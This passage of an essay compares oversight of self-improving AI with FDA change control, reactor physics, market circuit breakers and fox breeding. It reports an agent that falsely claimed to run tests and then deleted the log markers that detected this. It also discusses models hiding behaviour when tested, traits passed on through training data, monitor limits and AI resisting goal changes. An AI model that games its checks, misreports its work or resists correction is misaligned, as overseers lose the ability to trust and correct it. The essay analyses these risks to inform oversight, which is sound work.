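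The FDA is in effect approving a range of designs and a test for choosing among them. For this to work, the maker must know in advance what will change, the test must measure what matters for safety, and the program must be unable to pass without doing the job. A program that reads medical scans can meet all three conditions, but a general agent may meet none, since nobody can list its uses and it may recognise the test. A plan could still cover a narrower claim about the agent, such as the most money it can spend in a day.

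### New memories and new tools

After an AI system is assessed, it can change by storing memories, gaining tools, rewriting its own code or weights (the parameters set in training), or helping to build the model that replaces it.

An agent that saves notes between tasks can start behaving differently while its weights stay the same. Suppose it records that a security check always gives false alarms, then reads the note the next day and skips the check. Its developers changed nothing, but they tested the agent without that note. The message board in the Hugging Face incident had a similar effect on hundreds of agents at once.

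Adding a tool can matter even more. For an agent with three tools, a fourth raises the number of possible ten-step sequences of tool calls from 59,049 to 1,048,576.

Ordinary change control suits an agent's tools, because a company can require approval for each tool and have software block unapproved ones. Memory is harder because it changes as the agent works, and an agent that had to wait for a review of every note would be of little use. But developers can usually read the notes, delete them after a set time, or plant misleading ones in a test to see how the agent responds.

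### Systems that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the new version was better. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. At each step, it picks an agent to examine records of its own failures, propose an improvement and edit its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model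 that the agents used did not change, so all the gains came from the code around it.

One experiment showed how such a process can defeat its own test. Some agents had claimed to run software tests that they never ran. The researchers tried to have the system fix this fault, which they detected using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to tamper with them, and got a perfect score without fixing the fault. Unlike Ofria's organisms, which could only adapt to a test, this agent could edit part of it. The researchers discovered this because they kept the code of every version in a sandbox. A change control plan for such a system would have to prevent the system from changing the test.

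*Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it, and updates its weights by training on that material. The researchers rewarded the model for material that improved its later answers. With this method, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

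As the model learned more passages, however, it did worse on earlier ones. An update meant to add one fact can damage knowledge that a previous test had confirmed. Engineers who replace a relief valve can usually work out what else to check, but nobody can yet do that reliably for a change to a network's weights. Developers would therefore have to repeat all the important tests after each update. But unlike chemical plant operators, they can save an exact copy of the old version and restore it if the new one fails.

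### AI's share of AI research

Today's commercial models mostly change when their developers release a new version, and AI systems now do much of the work on those versions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, according to company records, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged to production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

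The share of lines Claude wrote doesn't measure how much of the thinking it did. Anthropic says its engineers still direct and review the work, and that people remain better at choosing which problems to pursue. But review has become a bottleneck, and another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change. This extra check is useful, but in a retrospective test it would have caught only about a third of the bugs that got past the company's earlier checks and caused incidents on its website.

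In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The company made this measurement itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work.

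Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which the company's models improve. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. In August, the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a value above two described as plausible.

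The finding that Anthropic was below the threshold did not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

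Those two judgements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the process that produces models. Aviation regulators likewise certify an aircraft's design and separately approve the factory's system for building it. In a pilot programme, the FDA tried assessing software developers as well as their products, but concluded in 2022 that it would need new legal powers to make this work.

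Outsiders have only begun to assess the process at AI companies. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about risk. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, and its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the recent speed-up (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would show others how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

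An assessment of a secret design can still be valuable, and regulators routinely examine confidential designs. But a regulator can refuse to certify a design, whereas METR was invited by a company that could redact its report.

Anthropic has also adopted a simple form of change control. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The value of the wait also depends on how developers use it. A two-week delay at Flixborough would have helped only if someone had calculated the forces on the pipe in that time.

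### Keeping a property for fifty generations

Suppose the first model in a series would never sabotage its developers' work, and each model helps to build the next. If each generation keeps this property with probability 0.99, and a lost property never returns, the probability that all fifty generations keep it is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

A 1% risk of failure per generation becomes about 40% over the series. For the whole series to have a 95% chance of success, each generation would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

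This model leaves out the developers, who can test each version and reject it. Suppose their tests catch 90% of the versions that have lost the property and never fail a good one. If they replace each rejected version with a new attempt, the chance that an accepted version is bad falls from 1% to about 0.1%:

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

With re-evaluation, the probability of keeping the property for fifty generations rises to about 0.95. But if 80% of the bad versions recognise the test and behave well during it, the tests catch only 18% of them, and the probability falls to about 0.66. Re-evaluation solves the inheritance problem only as far as the evaluations work, which becomes harder to ensure if each successor is more capable than its checkers.

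Developers may also repair a fault after they have accepted a version. If they have an even chance of restoring a lost property in each later generation, the probability that the fiftieth model has it is about 0.98, even if they never reject a version. This assumes that the faulty models do no irreparable harm in the meantime and do not obstruct the repair. Developers can retrain present systems, but MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a sufficiently powerful future system with the wrong goal would resist attempts to change it, because the change would make its existing goal less likely to be achieved.

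The assumption that generations are independent may also be wrong. If developers were 99% sure that their training method works, and a method that works once always works, the probability for the whole series would be 0.99, however long it was. But a method that works on today's models may become less reliable as models grow more capable, and then 0.99 is too high for the later steps. The example shows how small risks can accumulate, but it can't be used to estimate the actual risk.

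Faults can also pass between generations in ways that a review would miss. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) with a back door. When it compiled clean source code for a new version of itself, it inserted the back door into the new compiler, even though the source code did not contain it.

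In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report a comparable effect in language models. They told one model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Developers who use one model to write training data for the next therefore can't rule out inherited traits by reading the data, but using a model from a different family to write it might prevent this.

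### Proving that a successor is safe

A mathematical proof that every successor is safe would leave no 1% risk to compound, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described an obstacle to this approach in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

They considered an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a smarter system will find options that the first agent never considered. It therefore has to trust the successor's proofs in general. For any statement P, such as "this action is safe", it needs to establish:

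if the successor can prove P, then P is true

If an agent and its successor use the same proof system, the agent has to show that its own proofs are trustworthy. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a system that can do ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The agent can therefore endorse conclusions it could have reached alone, but not the new ones it built the successor to reach.

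The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. That successor can approve only a successor that uses an even weaker one, so after many successors the proof system may be too weak to be useful.

The result applies to agents that demand proof, and no present AI system chooses its actions that way. Engineers don't demand proof either; they trust a new aircraft based on calculations and tests, and accept a small chance of being wrong. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can learn to trust its own future beliefs, which avoids the obstacle in that setting. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it concerns the accuracy of beliefs, so it would not show that a trained model's aims will survive in its successor.

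## Speed and the control of nuclear reactors

Developers can reject a faulty model only if they find the fault before the model does lasting harm, and a faster system leaves them less time. Nuclear engineers have long controlled a chain reaction that could, in principle, grow faster than any operator could respond. They can do so because uranium fission releases a small fraction of its neutrons after a delay, which slows the reaction's growth enough for them to control it. This delay has no obvious counterpart in AI.

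### Why operators can control a chain reaction

When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus releases energy and an average of 2.43 new neutrons. Some of these escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power stays level. Reactivity, ρ (rho), measures the distance from that state:

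ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power grows when its reactivity, ρ, is above zero. If each neutron generation took a ten-thousandth of a second and the multiplication factor, k, were 1.001, power would be about 22,000 times higher after one second, too fast a rise for any operator to respond to.

Reactors behave more slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. Prompt neutrons appear almost at the moment of fission. Delayed neutrons come from the radioactive decay of the fragments, which have half-lives of 0.23 to 55.7 seconds according to International Atomic Energy Agency training material. On average, delayed neutrons appear about 12.5 seconds after fission. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay adds 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds, to the average generation, making it roughly 800 times longer. As long as the reaction needs delayed neutrons to keep growing,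 their delay limits how fast it can grow.

The reactor period, T, is the time in which power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Two formulas approximate it:

T ≈ (β − ρ) / (λρ), when ρ is between 0 and β

T ≈ L / (ρ − β), when ρ is greater than β

Here β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, 0.0065. The decay constant λ is the rate at which the fragments release them, 0.08 per second, and L is the generation time of the prompt neutrons, 0.0001 seconds. Physicists call these one-group approximations because they replace the fragments' many half-lives with a single average delay.

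With a reactivity of 0.001, the first formula gives a period of about 69 seconds. After a quick initial jump of about 18%, power grows by only 1.5% a second, which gives an operator time to act. Increasing the reactivity by a factor of 7.5, to 0.0075, makes the growth almost 700 times faster. The second formula then gives a period of 0.1 seconds, and power would again rise 22,000-fold in a second.

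A reactor is prompt critical when ρ equals β, because the prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction alone. Operators stay well below this point. Both formulas break down near it, where the full equation gives a period of about 0.45 seconds. *Stable Period Equation*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, explains that the period changes smoothly through prompt criticality, which is only a convenient marker.

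The constants vary between reactors. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a Canadian training text, uses the same λ but gives β as 0.007 for fresh fuel and the prompt neutron lifetime as 0.001 seconds. Power in a reactor with that longer lifetime would grow one-tenth as fast as in the example if both were equally far past prompt critical. Engineers know these figures for each reactor before starting it.

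### Physical feedback and Chernobyl

In most designs, a rise in power lowers the reactivity. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, leaving fewer to cause fission. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the water also slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. This feedback works without a sensor, computer or person. The specially designed fuel in TRIGA research reactors ends a power pulse by itself, so operators even make these reactors prompt critical on purpose, as the IAEA notes.

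The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons, and water mainly to carry away heat. The water absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled, more were left to split uranium, which tended to raise the power. The opposing effect of the hot fuel outweighed this at full power but not at low power.

On the night of 25 April 1986, operators were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell much further than planned. To raise it, they withdrew nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons. They continued at about 200 megawatts, although the test plan called for at least 700. They had also switched off some of the automatic shutdown signals.

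At 1:23 the next morning, an operator pressed the emergency button that drives the rods back in. The rods needed about 18 seconds to travel the full distance. Each also had a graphite section below its absorbing part, which at first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, raising the reactivity there. Power surged within seconds. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), another Canadian training text, attributes the core's explosion to the rapid rise in power that follows prompt criticality.

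Soviet specialists had noticed this effect of the rods at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it. An international panel at first blamed mainly the operators, then in 1992 gave more weight to the design. Engineers later changed the rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of this type and added a faster shutdown system. At Chernobyl, the design and the operators' decisions together had removed the protection that delayed neutrons give, although the physics was as reliable there as anywhere else.

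### Automatic shutdown

Most power reactors shut down without waiting for an operator. Several independent sensors measure the neutron level, and if enough of them read above a set limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the rods then fall into the core in about two seconds.

If power is growing with period T and the response takes t seconds, power rises in the meantime by a factor of:

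growth during the response = e^(t/T)

With a period of 69 seconds, power rises by 3% while the rods fall. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives an increase by a factor of almost 500 million, so the fuel would be destroyed long before the rods arrived unless physical feedback stopped the reaction first. Automatic shutdown cuts the response time from perhaps half a minute to two seconds, but even that is fast enough only because delayed neutrons slow the reaction.

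Reactor engineers thus have a threshold known in advance, a delay provided by physics, and a machine that acts when one measurable quantity passes a limit. AI developers clearly lack the threshold. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that nuclear scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes extremely dangerous. Companies do set thresholds for their models, such as Anthropic's for AI that doubles the pace of progress. But that factor of two is a choice rather than a physical measurement like β, and no equation relates a model's test scores to the harm it could do.

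Whether the reactor analogy transfers to AI on delay and automatic shutdown depends on the kind of speed involved. An AI system can act faster than its overseers respond, or its developers can increase its capabilities faster than institutions respond.

### Trading programs and circuit breakers

Stock markets have long experience with programs that act faster than their supervisors. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used such a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report by two American regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, with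 more than half of the drop coming within about five minutes. Researchers still dispute how much this order contributed to the flash crash, as the event became known.

An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what had happened, but the pause interrupted the feedback. The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, did not trigger because they required a drop of 10%. Some individual shares traded for a cent before they recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

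American exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They also keep the price of each share within a moving band. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Regulators chose these percentages and revised them after experience, rather than deriving them from a theory of panics in the way that engineers can calculate the threshold for prompt criticality. They could revise the rules because markets survived the mistakes.

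On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, orders meant for the new software activated an old function that kept sending trades to the market. As a result, 212 customer orders produced about four million trades.

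Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm did not treat such emails as alerts. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them. Market circuit breakers gave little protection because they respond to prices, and a firm can lose a lot of money by buying slightly high and selling slightly low. An automatic cap on the size of Knight's positions would have limited the damage. According to a 2013 order by the American securities regulator, the firm had a $2 million limit on positions in the account that received the trades, but had not linked it to automatic controls on the system that sent the orders.

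These programs were simple, and only their speed made them hard to supervise. AI agents are also fast, but they can take a much wider range of actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They also work in parallel. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. More than two-thirds of the researchers run at least four agents at once. Nobody can read 46 hours of work a day, so people already have to rely on samples, summaries and automatic checks.

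### The measured pace of AI development

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, so the horizon measures the task's difficulty, not how long an agent works. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original series showed the horizon doubling every four months.

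If capability kept doubling every four months, its period in the reactor sense would be about 5.8 months. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and the horizon would grow by about 8% in two weeks, so an evaluator could keep up. The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from the first proposal to entry into force, long enough for ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about 1,000. A longer horizon doesn't mean proportionally more danger, but the comparison shows that speed is a bigger problem for legislators than for evaluators.

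The trend is uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on its established tasks unreliable, and the best models had reached that range by May. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America says some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

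*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a straight line on METR's chart of time horizons does not show that AI improved at a constant rate.

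The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a second measure. According to the iXBT article, Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. These figures agree with METR's trend but don't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from METR's own measurements.

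Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI capabilities clearly began improving faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. It adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Progress may have accelerated further at Anthropic. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the company's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam objects that some of Anthropic's earlier gains came from catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the calculations used in training) was not the cause.

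Naam's main criticism is that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, models handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He derives an estimate for OpenAI from the index and METR's chart that is 33 times higher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the general point, because none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees.

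A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement at lower reliability. According to iXBT, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they assign.

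An agent with 80% reliability may not be reliable enough to replace an employee. But even 46% can be too high for a safety argument, because an agent that can try a harmful task repeatedly needs to succeed only once. Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that full automation will come soon, but a weaker reason to relax the limits on what agents can attempt.

None of these measures is an AI equivalent of reactivity. The closest equivalent would be how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, which METR's 1.9, a comparison of two growth rates, does not measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes her, reports that even most people in her field expect the extreme risks to be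 a few years away. Nuclear engineers who know a reactor's reactivity do not have several-fold disagreements about its period.

AI development has physical delays because companies need time to build data centres and train models, but these delays may be too short for some kinds of oversight. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one a month, and that METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. At that rate, a developer could finish two more models during an 11-week assessment like METR's. Developers can add a delay, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but a competitor can skip it, whereas every uranium reactor has delayed neutrons regardless of who owns it.

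### What automatic protection must recognise

One reply to concerns about speed is that human reaction time does not matter because machines can guard other machines. Examples from reactors and markets support much of this argument, since no operator could shut down a reactor in two seconds and no official could have assessed the futures market in five seconds.

AI is easier to stop than a reactor in one respect. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6% of its operating heat through radioactive decay, so operators have to keep cooling it. A model does nothing once the computers running it stop, and developers can save its exact state for investigation. But stopping a model does not recall an email it has sent or a file it has copied elsewhere, so safeguards have to act before harmful output leaves the system.

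The protection also has to detect the harm. The neutron level in a reactor is a direct measure of the danger. A share price is a less direct measure, and it largely did not reflect Knight Capital's losses. Software can easily measure how much money an AI agent spends and how many messages it sends, and can enforce limits on both at any speed. But an agent that sends a customer's file to an outside address may be doing its job or leaking data. To tell the difference, the protection needs information about what the file contains, who may receive it and what the user authorised.

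Developers can have another model make that judgement, but its errors may mean that people still have to do slow checks. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless actions. It raises about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, each day's alarms take about 168 hours to check, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

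The company could instead block every flagged action without a check. It would lose only 0.1% of its agents' harmless work, which is acceptable if a blocked action is easy to repeat, but not in a hospital or a power grid, where stopping may itself be dangerous. Blocking also works less well against agents that try again in another way, as some did before the Hugging Face incident.

Protection against overly rapid development would have to detect when a model has gained a dangerous ability. Training compute is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. But if METR is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, compute measurements would have shown nothing unusual. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they take weeks and a model may detect that it is being tested. A developer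 could easily write software that blocks the next training run until the current model has passed such a test, but this would protect people only if a dangerous model reliably failed it.

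## Capability advantage over overseers and the handling of animals

Slowing an AI system down gives its overseers time to check its work, but time helps only if they can tell good work from bad. A chess beginner with an hour for every move will still lose to a grandmaster who has a few seconds. A system with a capability advantage may be better than its overseers at finding a flaw in a program or predicting where a plan will lead.

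People often discuss an AI's capability advantage over its overseers using analogies where either the AI is an animal and humans are its handlers, or humans are the animal.

### Humans as handlers and humans as gorillas

In *The New Breed* (2021), Kate Darling, who studies robots at the MIT Media Lab, argues that animals are a better model for robots than people are. Oxen, pigeons and dogs act on their own and have abilities that humans lack, and people have worked with them for thousands of years. Societies also had to decide who pays when an animal does damage, as in ancient laws about oxen that gored people. Darling uses this history to consider who should be responsible when a robot hurts someone.

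Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, doubts that humans will remain the handlers. Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* that Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be very sure that the grown tiger won't want to kill him. Hinton called this the best way to understand the problem "emotionally". He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, which he called a wild guess. The analogy illustrates his worry but doesn't independently support that estimate.

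In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts humans in the animals' position. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide about forests and hunting. Humans gained this control without having to hate gorillas. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

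Darling and Russell could both be right, because Darling writes mostly about present and near-future robots and Russell about later systems. The tiger cub analogy illustrates the change from the first case to the second. Whether people can handle an AI system as they handle animals depends on which of a handler's advantages they still have.

### What handlers rely on

An adult tiger can easily kill its keeper, but a zoo can still contain it, partly because the keeper plans further ahead than the tiger does. Before cleaning the enclosure, the keeper lures the tiger into another room with food and locks the door, and the tiger doesn't plan ways to defeat this routine between cleanings. The zoo also controls the tiger's food, enclosure and breeding, and an experienced keeper can usually tell what the tiger is doing and whether it is agitated.

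People took a long time to gain control over the breeding of some species. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) describes how nineteenth-century fur traders repeatedly failed to breed foxes in captivity. The foxes escaped, most would not breed, and females often ate their young. Two farmers on Prince Edward Island, in Canada, succeeded after building large enclosures with hollow logs for dens.

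Developers control current AI systems more completely in some ways than any farmer controls a fox. They choose the training, own or rent the computers, and can stop a model or restore an earlier copy. People still plan further ahead than AI on most large projects. But they are already less able to judge what a system is doing. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

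An animal's handler can plan better than the animal and judge what it does. Overseers would lose the first advantage if a later AI system planned better than they did, and the second if they couldn't evaluate its work. Controlling the computers it runs on could still protect them, because a less capable party can hold more power. But that control would have to hold even if the system looked for gaps in it or tried to persuade someone to loosen it.

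### Breeding foxes for tameness

Handlers can also change an animal's temperament, which matters more as the animal becomes harder to restrain. The best-known experiment in changing temperament began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, where the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to turn foxes into something like dogs. According to *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999), he believed that tameness, more than any other quality, determined how well an animal adapted to life with humans.

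Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment, tested hundreds of foxes every year. As she explains in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, she wore two-inch-thick gloves, approached each cage, opened the door and placed a stick inside. The calmest foxes got the highest scores. About the tamest 10% of each generation became parents, according to *Human Social Evolution*. The researchers did not train the foxes, because they wanted any change to come from inheritance.

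Most of the first foxes either attacked or cowered. In the fourth and fifth generations, some pups wagged their tails when Trut approached. In the sixth, a few whined for attention and licked people as dogs do. Trut and her colleagues called these foxes elites. Elites made up 2% of the sixth generation and about 70% of the tame population by 2017, after 58 generations.

To check that the change was genetic, the researchers also bred a line of foxes for aggression and exchanged embryos between pregnant females of the two lines. Coat colours showed which line each pup came from. The pups generally behaved like their genetic mothers, whoever gave birth to them. In one litter, the tame pups ran to greet people, while their aggressive foster mother growled at the pups and threw them back into the nest.

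Geneticists predict the effect of this kind of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

Here S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that offspring can inherit, and R is the change in the next generation's average. In a normally distributed population, the top 10% score on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If heritability were one third, selecting that group would shift each generation by about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations would add almost six, making the average fox calmer than practically any fox in the original population. Mild selection can therefore produce an extreme result if breeders repeat it, though these figures are only illustrative.

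Belyaev's selection worked quickly on the foxes because the calmness he wanted was already common enough to select. Lord and colleagues found that the foxes descended from Prince Edward Island farm foxes, which were unusually friendly and which people had bred in captivity since the 1880s. Belyaev picked exceptionally calm foxes from this stock. When he tried a similar experiment with wild river otters, few of them bred and he gave up.

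### What a test of tameness leaves unknown

The breeder's equation applies to the trait that breeders measure. Suppose they also care about a hidden trait that is equally heritable and has a genetic correlation of r with the measured one. In each generation, the hidden trait changes by r × R, in units of its own standard deviation. If r is 0.5, it improves half as fast as the test scores, and if r is zero, selection doesn't improve it even when every fox passes the test.

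Testing a fox with a gloved hand and a stick does not show how it will treat a stranger near its home. In 1974 Trut moved into a house with Pushinka, a tame fox who had never been truly aggressive to anyone. One evening Pushinka ran at a passing night guard and barked like a guard dog, stopping when Trut spoke calmly to the man. Trut took this as proof of doglike loyalty, and it may have been, but the test could not have revealed this behaviour.

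Domestication often changes how easily an animal's basic drives are triggered without removing them, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla kept for fur production*. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for low fear of humans, the birds became calmer but were as motivated as before to perch and bathe in dust. A calmer animal may therefore still have the drive that worries its keeper, but need a stronger trigger than the keeper's test provides.

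*Being a Dog* reports that the researchers found much less of the stress hormone cortisol in the tame foxes' blood. This makes it less likely that the foxes were frightened but had stopped showing it. Researchers who study a network's internal activity are looking for similar evidence about AI.

Lord and colleagues found that most of the doglike features, such as floppy ears and spotted coats, that people often attribute to the experiment's selection for tameness existed before the experiment started. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* adds that they also appeared in the foxes bred for aggression. The experiment therefore gives developers little reason to hope that selecting for good behaviour in tests would bring other good traits along with it.

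AI developers have some advantages over Belyaev. They can change a model's parameters many times a day, while his foxes produced one generation a year. Language models are also trained first on human writing, which contains plenty of cooperative behaviour to reinforce. But a fox could not have known that biting the glove would keep it from breeding, so it had no reason to hide its aggression. A model that recognises a test may have a reason to hide how it would otherwise behave.

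Belyaev's breeding also left the balance of ability between fox and human almost unchanged. Domesticated animals have nearly the same cognitive abilities as their wild ancestors, and a tame fox is no better at opening cages. AI developers, by contrast, train each new model to be more capable while they try to shape its conduct. If they misjudge its temperament, they may be less able to restrain it than they were to restrain the previous one.

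Hinton now hopes that caring instincts could replace restraints on AI systems. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports Hinton's claim that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Hinton argues that an AI system with a mother's instincts would want to keep them, even if it could rewrite itself, because losing them would harm the people it cared for. A baby's control over its mother depends on instincts that evolved in her and that the baby never has to check. Developers would have to create such instincts in an AI system and check that they had succeeded before relying on the system to care for people.

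### How often the weaker side wins

Chess players measure differences in ability with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. A player who is d points below an opponent has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

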